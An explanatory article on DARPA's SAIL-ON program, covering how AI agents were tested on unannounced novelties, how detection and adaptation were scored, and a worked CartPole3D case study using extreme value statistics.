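# How AI agents detected and adapted to novelty in DARPA's SAIL-ON evaluations

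## What SAIL-ON was and how its tests were set up

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks such as playing Monopoly, balancing a pole on a cart or naming what a picture shows. The agents had to notice unannounced changes in their tasks and cope with them. Six other teams designed the changes. Most of the tasks were games or simulations.

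### The problem

When DARPA announced the program in February 2019, its manager, Ted Senator, used chess to explain the problem. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), he asked readers to imagine that the rules changed in the middle of a game. The board might grow, rooks might start moving like bishops, or the aim might become capturing all the opponent's pawns instead of checkmating the king. A program trained on ordinary chess would keep playing by the old rules. Senator wanted it to recognize that the world had changed, characterize the change (work out what kind it was), adapt its play, and then update its model of the world.

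The usual way to handle a surprise is to train the system more, which takes a lot of data. Makers of self-driving cars had collected data from tens of millions of miles of driving, including rare events. Senator thought it impractical to gather similar data for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile territory, let alone for autonomous systems in the air or at sea. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) pointed out that reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, also needs millions of repeated runs, which nobody can supply for a physical setting without a simulator.

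Langley gave the example of an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water. It strays into a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and strong currents drag it off course, and near a volcanic vent new chemical reactions degrade its batteries. As Langley defined the task, the agent has expertise that works well enough in a known range of environments, and limited experience of an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have made it perform worse. It must find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. Since only part of the world has changed, relearning everything would take too long and discard knowledge that still applies.

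DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the call for research proposals, defined novelty broadly, as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. In the tests, novelty meant a change in the task or its surroundings that the agent had not trained on and that nobody had told its designers about.

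### Keeping the evaluators apart from the developers

SAIL-ON aimed to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterizing novelty, create AI systems that act effectively when they encounter it, and demonstrate and evaluate those systems in several domains. A domain is a task and the world it takes place in, such as Monopoly.

The third goal raised a problem of method. The solicitation criticized existing research because the people who developed a solution also created the novelties used to test it. If a developer plans to test a Monopoly agent by adding an extra die, for example, they are unlikely to write code that assumes a fixed number of dice. The test then measures how well the agent handles a change its designer foresaw. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, gave this as the reason for what they called a firewall between evaluators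 and agent designers. They argued that experiments without one misrepresent what an agent can do in an open world and often lead to over-engineered applications that fail once deployed.

DARPA's contracts separated the evaluation teams, which generated novelties, from the teams that built agents, and a group that wanted to do both had to submit two proposals. Each evaluation team would write a novelty generator, software that introduces changes into a domain. DARPA preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that picked from a long prepared list. A third group, from government laboratories and federally funded research centers, would verify the agents independently and build a military test. Every agent also had to be tested in more than one domain, so that a team could not succeed with a program tailored to a single game.

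In at least one test, the developers knew nothing about the novelties in advance, and the evaluators knew nothing about the agent's design. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes this test, in which the team that had created the Monopoly domain tested a Monopoly agent on more than 60 novelties. A test in which an evaluation team chooses and runs novelties that the developers have not seen is a sealed evaluation.

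The developers also tested their agents themselves. DARPA recognized that they would need their own novelty generators for research and encouraged them to share these. Many published figures come from these self-run tests, and some papers report results from both these and the sealed evaluations. In self-run tests, the developers chose the novelties or knew them beforehand. That advance knowledge, which DARPA's firewall was meant to prevent, makes a high score weaker evidence. However, outside reviewers have trouble checking the sealed evaluations because their contents are secret.

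The firewall hid the specific changes but not the general categories they came from. DARPA required evaluators and developers to maintain the list of novelty types together. *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022) names contributors from both groups, including the Australian National University, whose researchers built the Angry Birds tests, and Tufts University, Xerox PARC and Charles River Analytics, whose researchers built agents. A developer therefore knew that an opponent's goals might change, but not which opponent or which goal.

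### Domains and phases

The solicitation outlined 42 months of work, with a first phase of 18 months and two more of 12 months each. Each of the three major evaluations added novelty types and domains. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight novelty types in three domains and a military one. In the last phase, the teams also expected agents to characterize each novelty in a language that the agent and domain teams had agreed on.

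Five of the domains were interactive: CartPole, the shooting game VizDoom, Monopoly, a physics game modeled on Angry Birds, and Polycraft, which is based on Minecraft. The others, which the program called perceptual, were recognition tasks in which the agent labeled images or human activities. In an interactive task, the agent pursues a goal, and its actions change the world and give it information about what has changed. An agent in a recognition task can only label what it receives and depends on outside feedback, such as the correct labels for a few unfamiliar images.

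*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated mission in which an AI agent controls a fighter jet. The jet must destroy an enemy ammunition store while avoiding two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent can complete the mission as long as the missiles keep their usual range. When the range increases, the missiles shoot the jet down, and an agent with no notion of novelty sends more aircraft along the same course and loses those too.

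### The types of novelty

The program revised its list of novelty types several times, and the published results do not all use the same version. Langley reported that Senator's initial list had nine types: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Early results use a scheme based on the first three.

- A class novelty brings in a kind of thing that did not exist before. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) gives a biased die in Monopoly as an example, while conceding that a biased die may not really belong to an unseen class.
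- An attribute novelty changes a property of something familiar. The Boardwalk square turns from blue to lime green, or its rent changes.
- A representation novelty changes how the world appears to the agent. Turning the Angry Birds screen upside down would be one. It has less relevance to a Monopoly program that receives the state of the game as symbols and never sees a picture of the board.

Teams split each of these into easy, medium and hard versions. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), which covers another Monopoly agent, reports its sealed results for nine combinations, from easy class novelties to hard representation novelties.

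The final scheme, which the program called the novelty hierarchy, has eight types. The table follows Holder and colleagues' version and uses their chess examples. The phases come from Chadwick, Chao and colleagues.

| Type | What is new | Example in chess | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board has more columns | 1 |
| Agents | Other entities that have goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | 2 |
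| Actions | The behavior of other agents | The opponent takes more time over each move | 2 |
| Relations | Fixed properties that connect several entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | 2 |
| Interactions | Behavior that affects several entities | Capturing a piece costs the agent a piece of its own | 2 |
| Environment | Features that belong to no particular entity | Every third turn, all pieces shift forward one square | 3 |
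| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type | 3 |
| Events | Changes of state that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay | 3 |

Each of the eight official definitions still starts from classes, attributes and representations. An agent novelty, for instance, is a new class, attribute or representation of an entity with goals. The sixth type was called "rules" in some versions, including the one in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023).

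The types in the hierarchy need not get harder from top to bottom, despite the name. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) wrote in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that the term "hierarchy" had survived for historical reasons and that no ranking was required. They also reported that the definitions were loose enough for different groups to apply them by different standards. The program's guidance stated that researchers would disagree about what counts as goal-oriented behavior, that this was fine, and that random exploration could count as a goal.

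In the military examples, small differences can change a novelty's category. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues classify a missile launcher that becomes mobile as an action novelty, but one that becomes mobile and moves toward the jet as an interaction novelty. A broken sensor is a relation novelty if it sends no data and an interaction novelty if it sends false data. Comparing relation novelties in Monopoly with those in VizDoom, for example, is therefore less exact than the shared label implies.

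The difficulty grades are even more loosely defined. Doctor and colleagues explain that they describe how hard a novelty is to detect and accommodate, or adapt to. Each team set its own grades. In the military domain, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues proposed drawing the new missile range from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km for easy, 55 km for medium and 60 km for hard, though their first tests used fixed numbers. For the Monopoly agent in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, an easy action novelty was a new action that the agent could take without meeting any precondition. After the program, Holder and colleagues concluded that difficulty depends heavily on the agent and that there is no clear way to measure it in advance.

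### One trial

The basic unit of the tests was the trial, a series of instances that started normal and became novel at a point the agent did not know. An instance was one game, one episode or one image, depending on the domain. Pinto, Renz and colleagues describe the procedure in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*.

The agent first trains on normal instances only. So does a baseline agent, which is strong at the same task but has no mechanism for detecting or handling novelty. The trial then begins with more normal instances. The agent attempts each one once, in a fixed order, without knowing how many there will be.

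At some point in each trial, the evaluators switched to novel instances without signaling the change, which stayed in force until the trial ended. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* describes Monopoly tests in which a trial consisted of 100 games against three opponents programmed by the evaluators. The evaluators introduced the novelty during one of those games.

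After every instance, the evaluators record how well the agent did at its task and the agent's own estimate of the probability that a change has occurred. The agent also declares a threshold, and an estimate above it counts as a report of novelty. A report made before the change is a false alarm.

After each trial, the evaluators return the agent to its initial state so that nothing it learned about one novelty helps it in the next trial. They repeat the trial many times and vary when the novelty begins, which makes the averages more reliable.

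This is simpler than what Langley had in mind. He expected repeated changes in a single run, with performance falling and recovering after each one, so that the graph would look scalloped. In Pinto and colleagues' procedure, each trial has one permanent change, and the agent knows there will be only one, which an underwater vehicle could not assume.

After the change, performance typically drops for both the baseline agent and the agent under test. The baseline agent is unlikely to recover, because it keeps applying expertise that no longer fits. An agent that adapts regains some or all of its lost performance, and may end up doing better than before, since some novelties make the task easier. Pinto and colleagues call these bonus novelties, and they call a change that lowers the best achievable performance a hazard. Because novelties can make the task easier or harder, a raw score from the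 novel part of a trial means little by itself, so the program's formulas compare it with the baseline agent's performance.

Some agents' performance did not drop at all. Holder and colleagues report that this happened when the agent's method did not depend on the details that the novelty had altered. Such an agent is resilient, meaning that it maintains its performance without changing anything, and it can do so without ever reporting the novelty.

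## How detection and adaptation were scored

SAIL-ON scored detection and performance separately because an agent could keep winning without noticing a novelty, or notice it and keep losing. Holder and colleagues list the final eight measures. Three concern detection and five concern reaction, the program's word for how well the agent does its task after the novelty. The same measures work in every domain because they require only the agent's reports of novelty and the domain's existing score, such as the percentage of games won or images labeled correctly.

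### Detection

- The CDT share is the fraction of trials that the agent detected correctly. In a correctly detected trial (CDT), the agent reports novelty after it has begun and not before.
- The false-alarm share is the fraction of trials with at least one false alarm, or false positive, as the program's papers call it.
- Detection delay is the number of novel instances that pass before the agent reports the novelty, averaged over correctly detected trials only.

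One false alarm disqualifies a trial. If a Monopoly agent reports novelty in the third game, withdraws the report, and reports novelty again just after the rules change, the trial still counts as a false alarm.

Some early results report the CDT share under another name. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* calls it "novelty detection accuracy" (NDA), defined as the percentage of trials in which the agent detected the novelty without first raising a false alarm. This differs from accuracy in the usual sense, which would be the percentage of individual games that the agent correctly labeled as normal or novel.

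Papers also differ in how they count the delay. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of Angry Birds tests that uses the program's detection measures, includes the instance in which the agent reports novelty, so the best possible delay is 1. Pinto and colleagues count only the novel instances that the agent passed without reporting novelty, so the best possible delay is 0.

### Reaction

The reaction measures compare the agent with the baseline agent. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) sets the agent's performance in the changed world against the baseline agent's performance in the normal one:

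NRP = (agent's performance after the novelty) ÷ (baseline agent's performance before the novelty)

An NRP of 1 means that the agent does as well after the change as the baseline agent did before it. Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = (agent's performance after) ÷ (agent's performance after + baseline agent's performance after)

A PTI of 0.5 means that they do equally well, and anything higher means that the agent does better.

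Overall NRP and overall PTI cover all the novel instances in a trial. Initial NRP and initial PTI cover the first 10%, when the agent has had little time to adapt. Asymptotic PTI covers the last 10%, when an agent that can adapt should have done so.

### An invented trial

In this invented example, a trial consists of 40 normal Monopoly games followed by 60 novel ones, so the novelty begins in game 41. The agent and the baseline agent play the series separately, against the same opponents. The baseline agent wins 60% of its games before the novelty begins and 30% after. The agent wins 45% of its games after the novelty begins, and it reports the novelty in game 47.

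Games 41 to 46 pass before the report, so the delay is 6. The NRP is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, and the PTI is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. The agent wins three quarters as often as a strong player did under the normal rules, and 1.5 times as often as that player does under the new ones.

With 60 novel games, each 10% window contains six. Suppose the agent and the baseline agent each win one of games 41 to 46. The initial NRP is one sixth divided by 0.60, or about 0.28, and the initial PTI is 0.5. If the agent wins four of games 95 to 100 and the baseline agent wins two, the asymptotic PTI is about 0.67. This rise suggests that the agent adapted, but with only six games in a window, a single lucky win changes the figure considerably, so evaluators need many trials to get a usable average.

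Now move the agent's report from game 47 to game 30 and leave every game exactly as it was.

| Measure | Report in game 47 | Report in game 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trial | Yes | No |
| False alarm | No | Yes |
| Detection delay | 6 games | Not counted |
| Overall NRP | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Initial NRP | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Overall PTI | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Initial PTI | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asymptotic PTI | 0.67 | 0.67 |

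The trial no longer counts as correctly detected and drops out of the average delay. The reaction scores stay the same because they depend only on the games. A report in game 40, one game early, would have had the same effect as the report in game 30.

### Why the program did not rely on accuracy

A report of novelty one game early counted as a complete failure. Pinto and colleagues considered other measures, such as how many of the 100 games the agent labeled correctly, but argued that they are unsuitable because the games in a trial come in a fixed order with a single change.

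If the agent in the invented trial keeps reporting novelty once it has started, starting in game 47 makes it wrong about games 41 to 46, for an accuracy of 94%. Starting in game 40 makes it wrong about only that game, for an accuracy of 99%. Accuracy therefore ranks this false alarm above a correct detection. But the agent does not know in game 40 how many normal games remain, so it is only luck that its false alarm comes one game early rather than thirty. For this reason, Pinto and colleagues wanted a measure that treats all false alarms alike.

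Accuracy also depends on the mix of instances. In a trial with 10 normal instances and 100 novel ones, an agent that calls everything novel from the start is right 91% of the time. The other standard measures have problems of their own:

- Balanced accuracy averages the agent's success rate on normal instances and its success rate on novel ones, which removes the effect of the mix. But it gives 0.5 to an agent that calls everything novel and also to one that calls everything normal. Neither has detected anything, so both should get 0.
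- Precision is the proportion of the agent's reports that are correct. If the agent makes no reports in a trial, there is nothing to divide by.
- Recall is the proportion of novel instances that the agent reports as novel. It ignores false alarms, so in the invented trial it rises from 90% to 100% when the first report moves from game 47 to game 30.

None of these measures counts how many novel instances passed before the first report. Pinto and colleagues drew on methods for monitoring data streams, which do measure delay but usually weigh it against the rate of false alarms. Their procedure considers only whether a trial contains any false alarms, not their rate.

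They proposed using the share of correctly detected trials (CDT) and the detection delay instead, with the share of false-alarm trials as an optional third measure. They tried these on two unnamed agents, A and B, in a research copy of Angry Birds, using 18 novelties they had introduced themselves. Each novelty had 50 trials, with 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 novel ones. On one novelty, agent A had no correctly detected trials and an accuracy of 16%. On another, agent B correctly detected the novelty in 54% of trials and raised no false alarms, but its accuracy was only 14%, partly because it took about 53 levels on average to report the change. Two other cases had the same accuracy, balanced accuracy and recall as each other, but their CDT shares were 44% and 74%.

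These examples are good reasons not to use accuracy alone. The program still calculated it for the recognition tasks. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics*, part of its scoring software, includes per-sample accuracy, precision and recall.

### Reading the detection scores

A low CDT share can mean that an agent missed many novelties or that it raised many false alarms. Since every trial is either correctly detected, spoiled by a false alarm or missed, the false-alarm share is enough to tell which:

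Share of missed trials = 1 − CDT share − false-alarm share

Two agents can have the same CDT share of 50% for different reasons. One with a false-alarm share of 50% missed no novelties but reports too readily, while one with a false-alarm share of zero missed half the novelties. The first needs to report less readily and the second more readily, but a paper that gives only the CDT share doesn't show which problem an agent has.

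Some of the difference may come from the threshold each agent sets for reporting novelty. With a lower threshold, an agent detects more novelties and detects them sooner, but also raises more false alarms. DARPA SAIL-ON's software calculates detection results at nine thresholds between 0.175 and 0.9, so one agent's estimates can produce nine different results.

Trial length also affects the scores, although Pinto and colleagues describe their measures as independent of the number of normal and novel instances. The formulas don't include those numbers, but a longer normal stretch gives the agent more chances to raise a false alarm. If an agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each normal game, and the games are independent, false alarms will spoil about 10% of trials with 10 normal games and about 33% of trials with 40. A longer novel stretch also gives a slow agent more time to detect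 the change. CDT shares from domains with different trial lengths are therefore hard to compare.

Detection delay leaves out the trials the agent missed, so it can make a better agent look worse. Suppose one agent detects only the two most obvious novelties out of ten, each after one game. Its average delay is 1 game. A second agent detects those two just as quickly and the other eight after 11 games each, so its average delay is 9 games. Pinto and colleagues generally prefer an agent with a high CDT share and a long delay to one with a low share and a short delay, reasoning that the agent with the high share can still be made faster.

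Including missed trials in the average detection delay creates a different problem, because it mixes slow detection with failure to detect. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) reported that its Monopoly system took 5.86 steps on average to detect a novelty. The system needed only one step whenever it detected a novelty, but the average also included the length of the games in which it detected nothing. The figure therefore cannot be compared with a delay calculated by the program's method.

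### Reading the reaction scores

A high NRP is easier to reach when the baseline agent is weak. If the baseline agent wins 60% of its normal games, an agent that wins every game after the novelty has an NRP of 1.67. If the baseline agent wins 90%, the same perfect record gives 1.11.

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* scores a Monopoly agent by dividing its win rate by a fixed baseline of 65%. By this measure, the agent already scored between 122% and 150% before any novelty appeared. A score above 100% after the novelty therefore doesn't show that the agent adapted, since a good player could reach it by continuing to play well.

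The novelty itself can also raise or lower NRP. Suppose a new rule makes Monopoly easier for the tested player, and the baseline agent's win rate rises from 60% to 80%. A tested agent that wins 75% of the novel games has a high NRP of 1.25, even though it does worse than the baseline agent, which doesn't try to adapt. The tested agent's PTI of 0.48 shows the shortfall. When a novelty makes the task harder, even the best possible response may leave NRP well below 1.

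Pinto and colleagues made this objection to NRP and proposed two more measures. Asymptotic novelty reaction performance (ANRP) compares the agent with the baseline agent near the end of the novel stretch, using the same formula as the program's asymptotic PTI. In their Angry Birds test, agent B scored only 0.12 on NRP for a novelty that made the game harder, but 0.74 on ANRP, so it was far ahead of the baseline by the end. The baseline was the average of three competition agents, because no single agent was clearly the best.

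Their other proposal, double-ended novelty reaction performance (DNRP), compares the agent with itself. It divides the agent's performance at the end of the novel stretch by the sum of its performance at the beginning and at the end. In the invented trial, the agent wins one of the first six novel games and four of the last six, so its DNRP is 0.8. A value of 0.5 means the agent performed equally well at both ends, which could mean it never adapted or adapted at once.

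The program's final list includes the CDT share, the delay and the false-alarm share that Pinto and colleagues proposed, and their ANRP, listed as asymptotic PTI. It omits DNRP, but comparing initial with asymptotic PTI provides some of the same information, since it shows whether the agent improved relative to the baseline agent as the trial went on.

Like NRP, PTI still leaves out the agent's own performance before the novelty. The agent in the invented trial, which wins 45% of the novel games, gets an NRP of 0.75 and a PTI of 0.6 whether it won 80% before the change and never recovered or won 45% all along and was unaffected by the novelty. Pinto and colleagues concluded that Agent B had adapted, but its ANRP of 0.74 and DNRP of about 0.5 could also have come from an agent whose ordinary way of playing happened to suit the new conditions. To separate adaptation from resilience, a reader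 needs the agent's score before the novelty, or a test of the same agent with its novelty handling switched off.

PTI can also exaggerate small differences when both agents do badly. If an agent wins 3% of its games and the baseline agent wins 1%, the agent's PTI is 0.75. If the baseline agent won 60% before the novelty, the agent's NRP is 0.05, which better reflects how badly it is playing.

### Variations between papers

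NRP is not always calculated the same way. Pinto and colleagues add the agent's performance to the denominator, so equal performance gives 0.5. The invented trial has an NRP of 0.75 by the program's formula and 0.43 by theirs.

*Program Metrics*, DARPA SAIL-ON's documentation for the recognition tasks, numbers the measures from M1 to M6, with M1 as the detection delay and M2 as the CDT share. In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, M1 is the CDT share and M2 is the false-alarm share. The documentation also uses the last 100 samples of a test as its final window, while the later list uses the last 10% of novel instances. It defines asymptotic PTI as one agent's performance divided by the other's, so equal performance would give 1 instead of 0.5.

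In some tests, the agent is told when the novelty begins. *NovPhy* calls this the informed setting and uses it to measure adaptation alone. In the uninformed setting, the agent also has to detect the change. The DARPA SAIL-ON documentation appears to make the same distinction between "given detection" and "system detection." A reaction score from an informed test doesn't show that the agent could have noticed the novelty unaided. *NovPhy* scores adaptation as the proportion of novel levels the agent passes, both across the whole novel stretch and at the end of it, without using a baseline agent.

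None of the program's eight measures covers characterization, which Pinto and colleagues left for future work. The scoring scheme that Chadwick, Chao and colleagues described for the military test did give credit for it. An agent scored 1 if it detected the novelty and characterized it successfully, and 0.5 if it detected the novelty but understood only enough to justify calling off the mission.

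## CartPole: balancing a pole while unfamiliar objects move about

CartPole is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning and one of SAIL-ON's simplest domains. A pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart to keep the pole from falling. In the usual 2D version, the agent can push the cart only left or right along a line. For SAIL-ON, researchers at Washington State University built a 3D version in which the cart moves across a floor while balls fly around it. In a sealed evaluation published in 2022, one agent detected every change to the balls or to how they moved, but hardly any of the other changes.

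### Which changes matter in flat CartPole

The physics of the flat version is simple enough to work out which changes should hurt an agent, as Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) did in their own experiments in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. The agent receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It has no direct reading of gravity, the pole's length or the strength of its own push. It fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center.

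They defined two quantities:

- Dissimilarity measures how differently two worlds behave. Start both from the same observed state, apply the same push, and take the squared difference between the states that follow, averaged over many starting states.
- Regret measures how much worse the agent does than it could have done. It is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action, where the loss is 1 if the next step breaks one of the limits and 0 otherwise.

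Their agent simulated a push to each side and chose the one that left the pole closer to upright. The researchers then changed the gravity, pole length or pushing force without updating the agent's simulation, and the agent balanced the pole just as well. It failed only when its push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it threw the pole over at once.

A steady sideways force hurt the agent's performance because it changed which push was correct. The agent did worse as the force increased, and once the force exceeded the agent's own push, no strategy could keep the pole up.

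An agent can therefore detect a change through its prediction errors even when the change does not lower its performance. In the conference version, *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, the same group called a changed pushing force a managed novelty, meaning a real change with little effect on performance. They added that an adaptive agent could estimate the hidden values from its observations and correct its simulation. HYDRA, an agent covered below with Angry Birds, similarly repairs its model of the world. Grabowicz and six co-authors also wrote a chapter on flat CartPole for *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, the book by the program's Novelty Working Group that Boult and Scheirer (2024) edited.

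### The 3D version

In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) describe the 3D environment and the agent they tested in it. The simulator has roughly 200 properties that evaluators can change. At each step, the agent pushes the cart forward, back, left or right, or does nothing. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, and the score is the fraction of those steps for which the pole stays up.

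The agent never receives a picture. Its only input is a list of numbers:

- six for the cart's position and velocity
- seven for the pole's orientation and velocity
- 24 for the walls
- six for the position and velocity of each ball

An arena without balls therefore gives 37 numbers, and one with six balls gives 73.

The sealed test used four types of novelty from the novelty hierarchy. Agent novelties changed properties of the balls, such as their number, size or stickiness. Action novelties changed how the balls moved, for example from random motion to attacks on the cart. Interaction novelties changed how the balls behaved toward one another, for example by coordinating their movements. Relation novelties changed the geometry and physics of the arena, for example with a tilted floor or different friction.

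The evaluators trained the baseline agent with deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action. The network had two layers of 512 units. After 500,000 training steps, the agent's average score settled at 0.8, or 160 of the 200 steps.

### How the agent balances the pole

Developers at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs built the WOW agent. Before each push, it copies the current situation into a simulator, tries the available actions and scores the results based on how far the pole leans and how close the nearest possible collision is. It does not learn a strategy by trial and error.

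The agent usually looks one step ahead. When a collision is likely or the agent believes the world is novel, it looks two steps ahead, which takes more computation.

Such predictions can be almost perfect in flat CartPole, but in the 3D version they are always slightly wrong, because the test system supplies truncated positions and velocities that are not enough to recreate the situation exactly. The agent must therefore distinguish errors caused by a novelty from those its simulator makes even without one.

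### How the agent detects novelty

The agent calculates 64 measures of how unusual its situation is. Of these, 34 are static and describe where objects are at the start of an episode. Another nine are dynamic and track the highest and lowest velocities. The remaining 21 are prediction errors, the differences between what the simulator predicted and what happened. Because the number of balls varies, the agent keeps only the highest and lowest values across all of them.

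The developers ran the agent 3,000 times in the normal world to learn what readings to expect. They recorded only the first 40 steps of each run to limit the number of collisions, which produce unusual readings even without novelty. For each measure, they fitted a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values.

This approach comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate such things as the height of a once-in-a-century flood. The central limit theorem explains why averages of many random values tend toward a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The Fisher-Tippett theorem is a similar result for maximums and minimums. If the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families.

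The Weibull family of distributions suits quantities with a fixed limit, such as a distance, which can't fall below zero. Boult and colleagues conceded that some of their measures, such as maximum velocity, have no obvious limit and might fit another family better. They used the Weibull for all 64 measures for simplicity and found that it worked well enough.

For a measure where high values are suspicious, the fitted curve gives the probability that a normal extreme would be lower than the observed value x:

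F(x) = 1 − exp(−((x − μ) ÷ σ)^ξ) when x is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise

Here μ is the point where the distribution starts, σ is its spread and ξ is its shape. The paper lists ξ as negative, but it must be positive for the probability to rise with x.

Suppose the measure is the speed of the fastest ball, and the fit gives μ = 5, σ = 2 and ξ = 2. These numbers are invented.

| Fastest ball | Calculation | F(x) |
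|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 − exp(−0.5²) | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1 − exp(−1.5²) | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 − exp(−2.5²) | 0.998 |

A speed of 6 is ordinary for a normal extreme, while a speed of 10 exceeds almost all of them. The formula also works in reverse to find the speed that corresponds to a chosen probability p:

threshold = μ + σ × (−ln(1 − p))^(1/ξ)

With p = 0.99, the threshold is 5 + 2 × √4.605, or about 9.3.

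At each step, the agent adds up the probabilities from its 64 measures and compares the total with 0.99. The total can exceed 1, so it is a score, not a probability. A single high score is poor evidence of novelty, since a trial of 200 episodes can contain 40,000 steps and a few will look strange by chance.

The agent therefore compares whole episodes. It summarizes each episode's scores by their mean and standard deviation, and calculates how far these are from the normal ones using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

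KL = ln(σₙ ÷ σₜ) + (σₜ² + (μₜ − μₙ)²) ÷ (2σₙ²) − ½

In this formula, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, n marks the normal world, and t marks the episode under test. If normal episodes have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a test episode with the same values has a divergence of 0. An episode with a mean of 0.3 and the same standard deviation has a divergence of 2.

The agent turns the divergence into a probability of novelty and accumulates it from one episode to the next. Evidence of a small but lasting change builds up, while the effect of one unlucky collision fades. Episodes that end in fewer than 40 steps provide too few readings for a reliable comparison, and the way the developers handled them weakened detection in very unstable worlds. To compensate, they added a rule, which they described as ad hoc, that raises the probability of novelty after several failures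 in a row.

The agent identifies the type of novelty by checking which measures look unusual. Unusual starting positions suggest an agent novelty, and unusual velocities suggest an action novelty. The developers expected prediction errors to reveal relation novelties, and the frequency of collisions and failures to reveal interaction novelties. The agent outputs a line of text with the number of violations for the balls, the cart and the pole.

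### Why a Gaussian does worse with rare extremes

Boult and colleagues also built a version of the agent that fits a Gaussian instead of a Weibull to each measure. They left the rest of the agent unchanged, including the KL comparison, which treats the scores as Gaussian.

A Gaussian has only two parameters, the mean and the standard deviation, and ordinary values largely determine both. These then fix how rare extreme values should be, regardless of how often they occur in the data. Suppose normal ball speeds have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Under a Gaussian, a speed above 9 should occur about once in 32,000 readings. If it actually occurs once in 500, about a third of normal 200-step episodes will contain one, and the agent will treat each as strong evidence of novelty.

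A Gaussian can also miss novel values. Balls cannot pass through a wall, so the distance between a ball's center and the wall has a minimum. A smaller ball can get closer than any ball did in training. A Weibull fitted to the smallest distances can detect this because it models where normal values stop. A Gaussian has no such limit, so the new distance may look normal.

The first Gaussian version raised a false alarm in every trial. The developers then made it ignore any value within three standard deviations of the mean, and used this version for the comparison.

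### The sealed test

The evaluators at Washington State University chose the novelties and ran the test. Each of the four types of novelty had three difficulty levels, with 30 runs at each level, for a total of 360 runs. Each run had 200 episodes, of which the first 20 to 40 were normal.

The paper also states that each run had 200 trials, which would make 72,000 trials in total. But its detection and false-alarm rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, within rounding, which fits 30 trials per level and 360 in total.

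The table gives the results for the Weibull version. Each score is the average fraction of the 200 steps for which the agent kept the pole up.

| Novelty | Difficulty | CDT share | Published delay (episodes) | WOW agent's score | Baseline agent's score | Overall PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Easy | 100% | 3.77 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Agents | Medium | 100% | 3.73 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
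| Agents | Hard | 100% | 3.77 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Actions | Easy | 100% | 15.27 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Actions | Medium | 100% | 6.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Actions | Hard | 100% | 4.03 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Relations | Easy | 0% | None detected | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Relations | Medium | 0% | None detected | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Relations | Hard | 10% | 7.43 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
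| Interactions | Easy | 0% | None detected | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Interactions | Medium | 3% | 5.10 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Interactions | Hard | 0% | None detected | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The agent raised no false alarms. It detected all 180 agent and action novelties, but only three of the 90 relation novelties and one of the 90 interaction novelties.

The agent detected action novelties labeled "hard" almost four times as fast as those labeled "easy", even though Boult and colleagues wrote that the evaluators made novelties harder to detect by making them more similar to the normal world. The hard ones also disrupted its balancing the most, so the label seems to describe how difficult they were to cope with rather than to detect.

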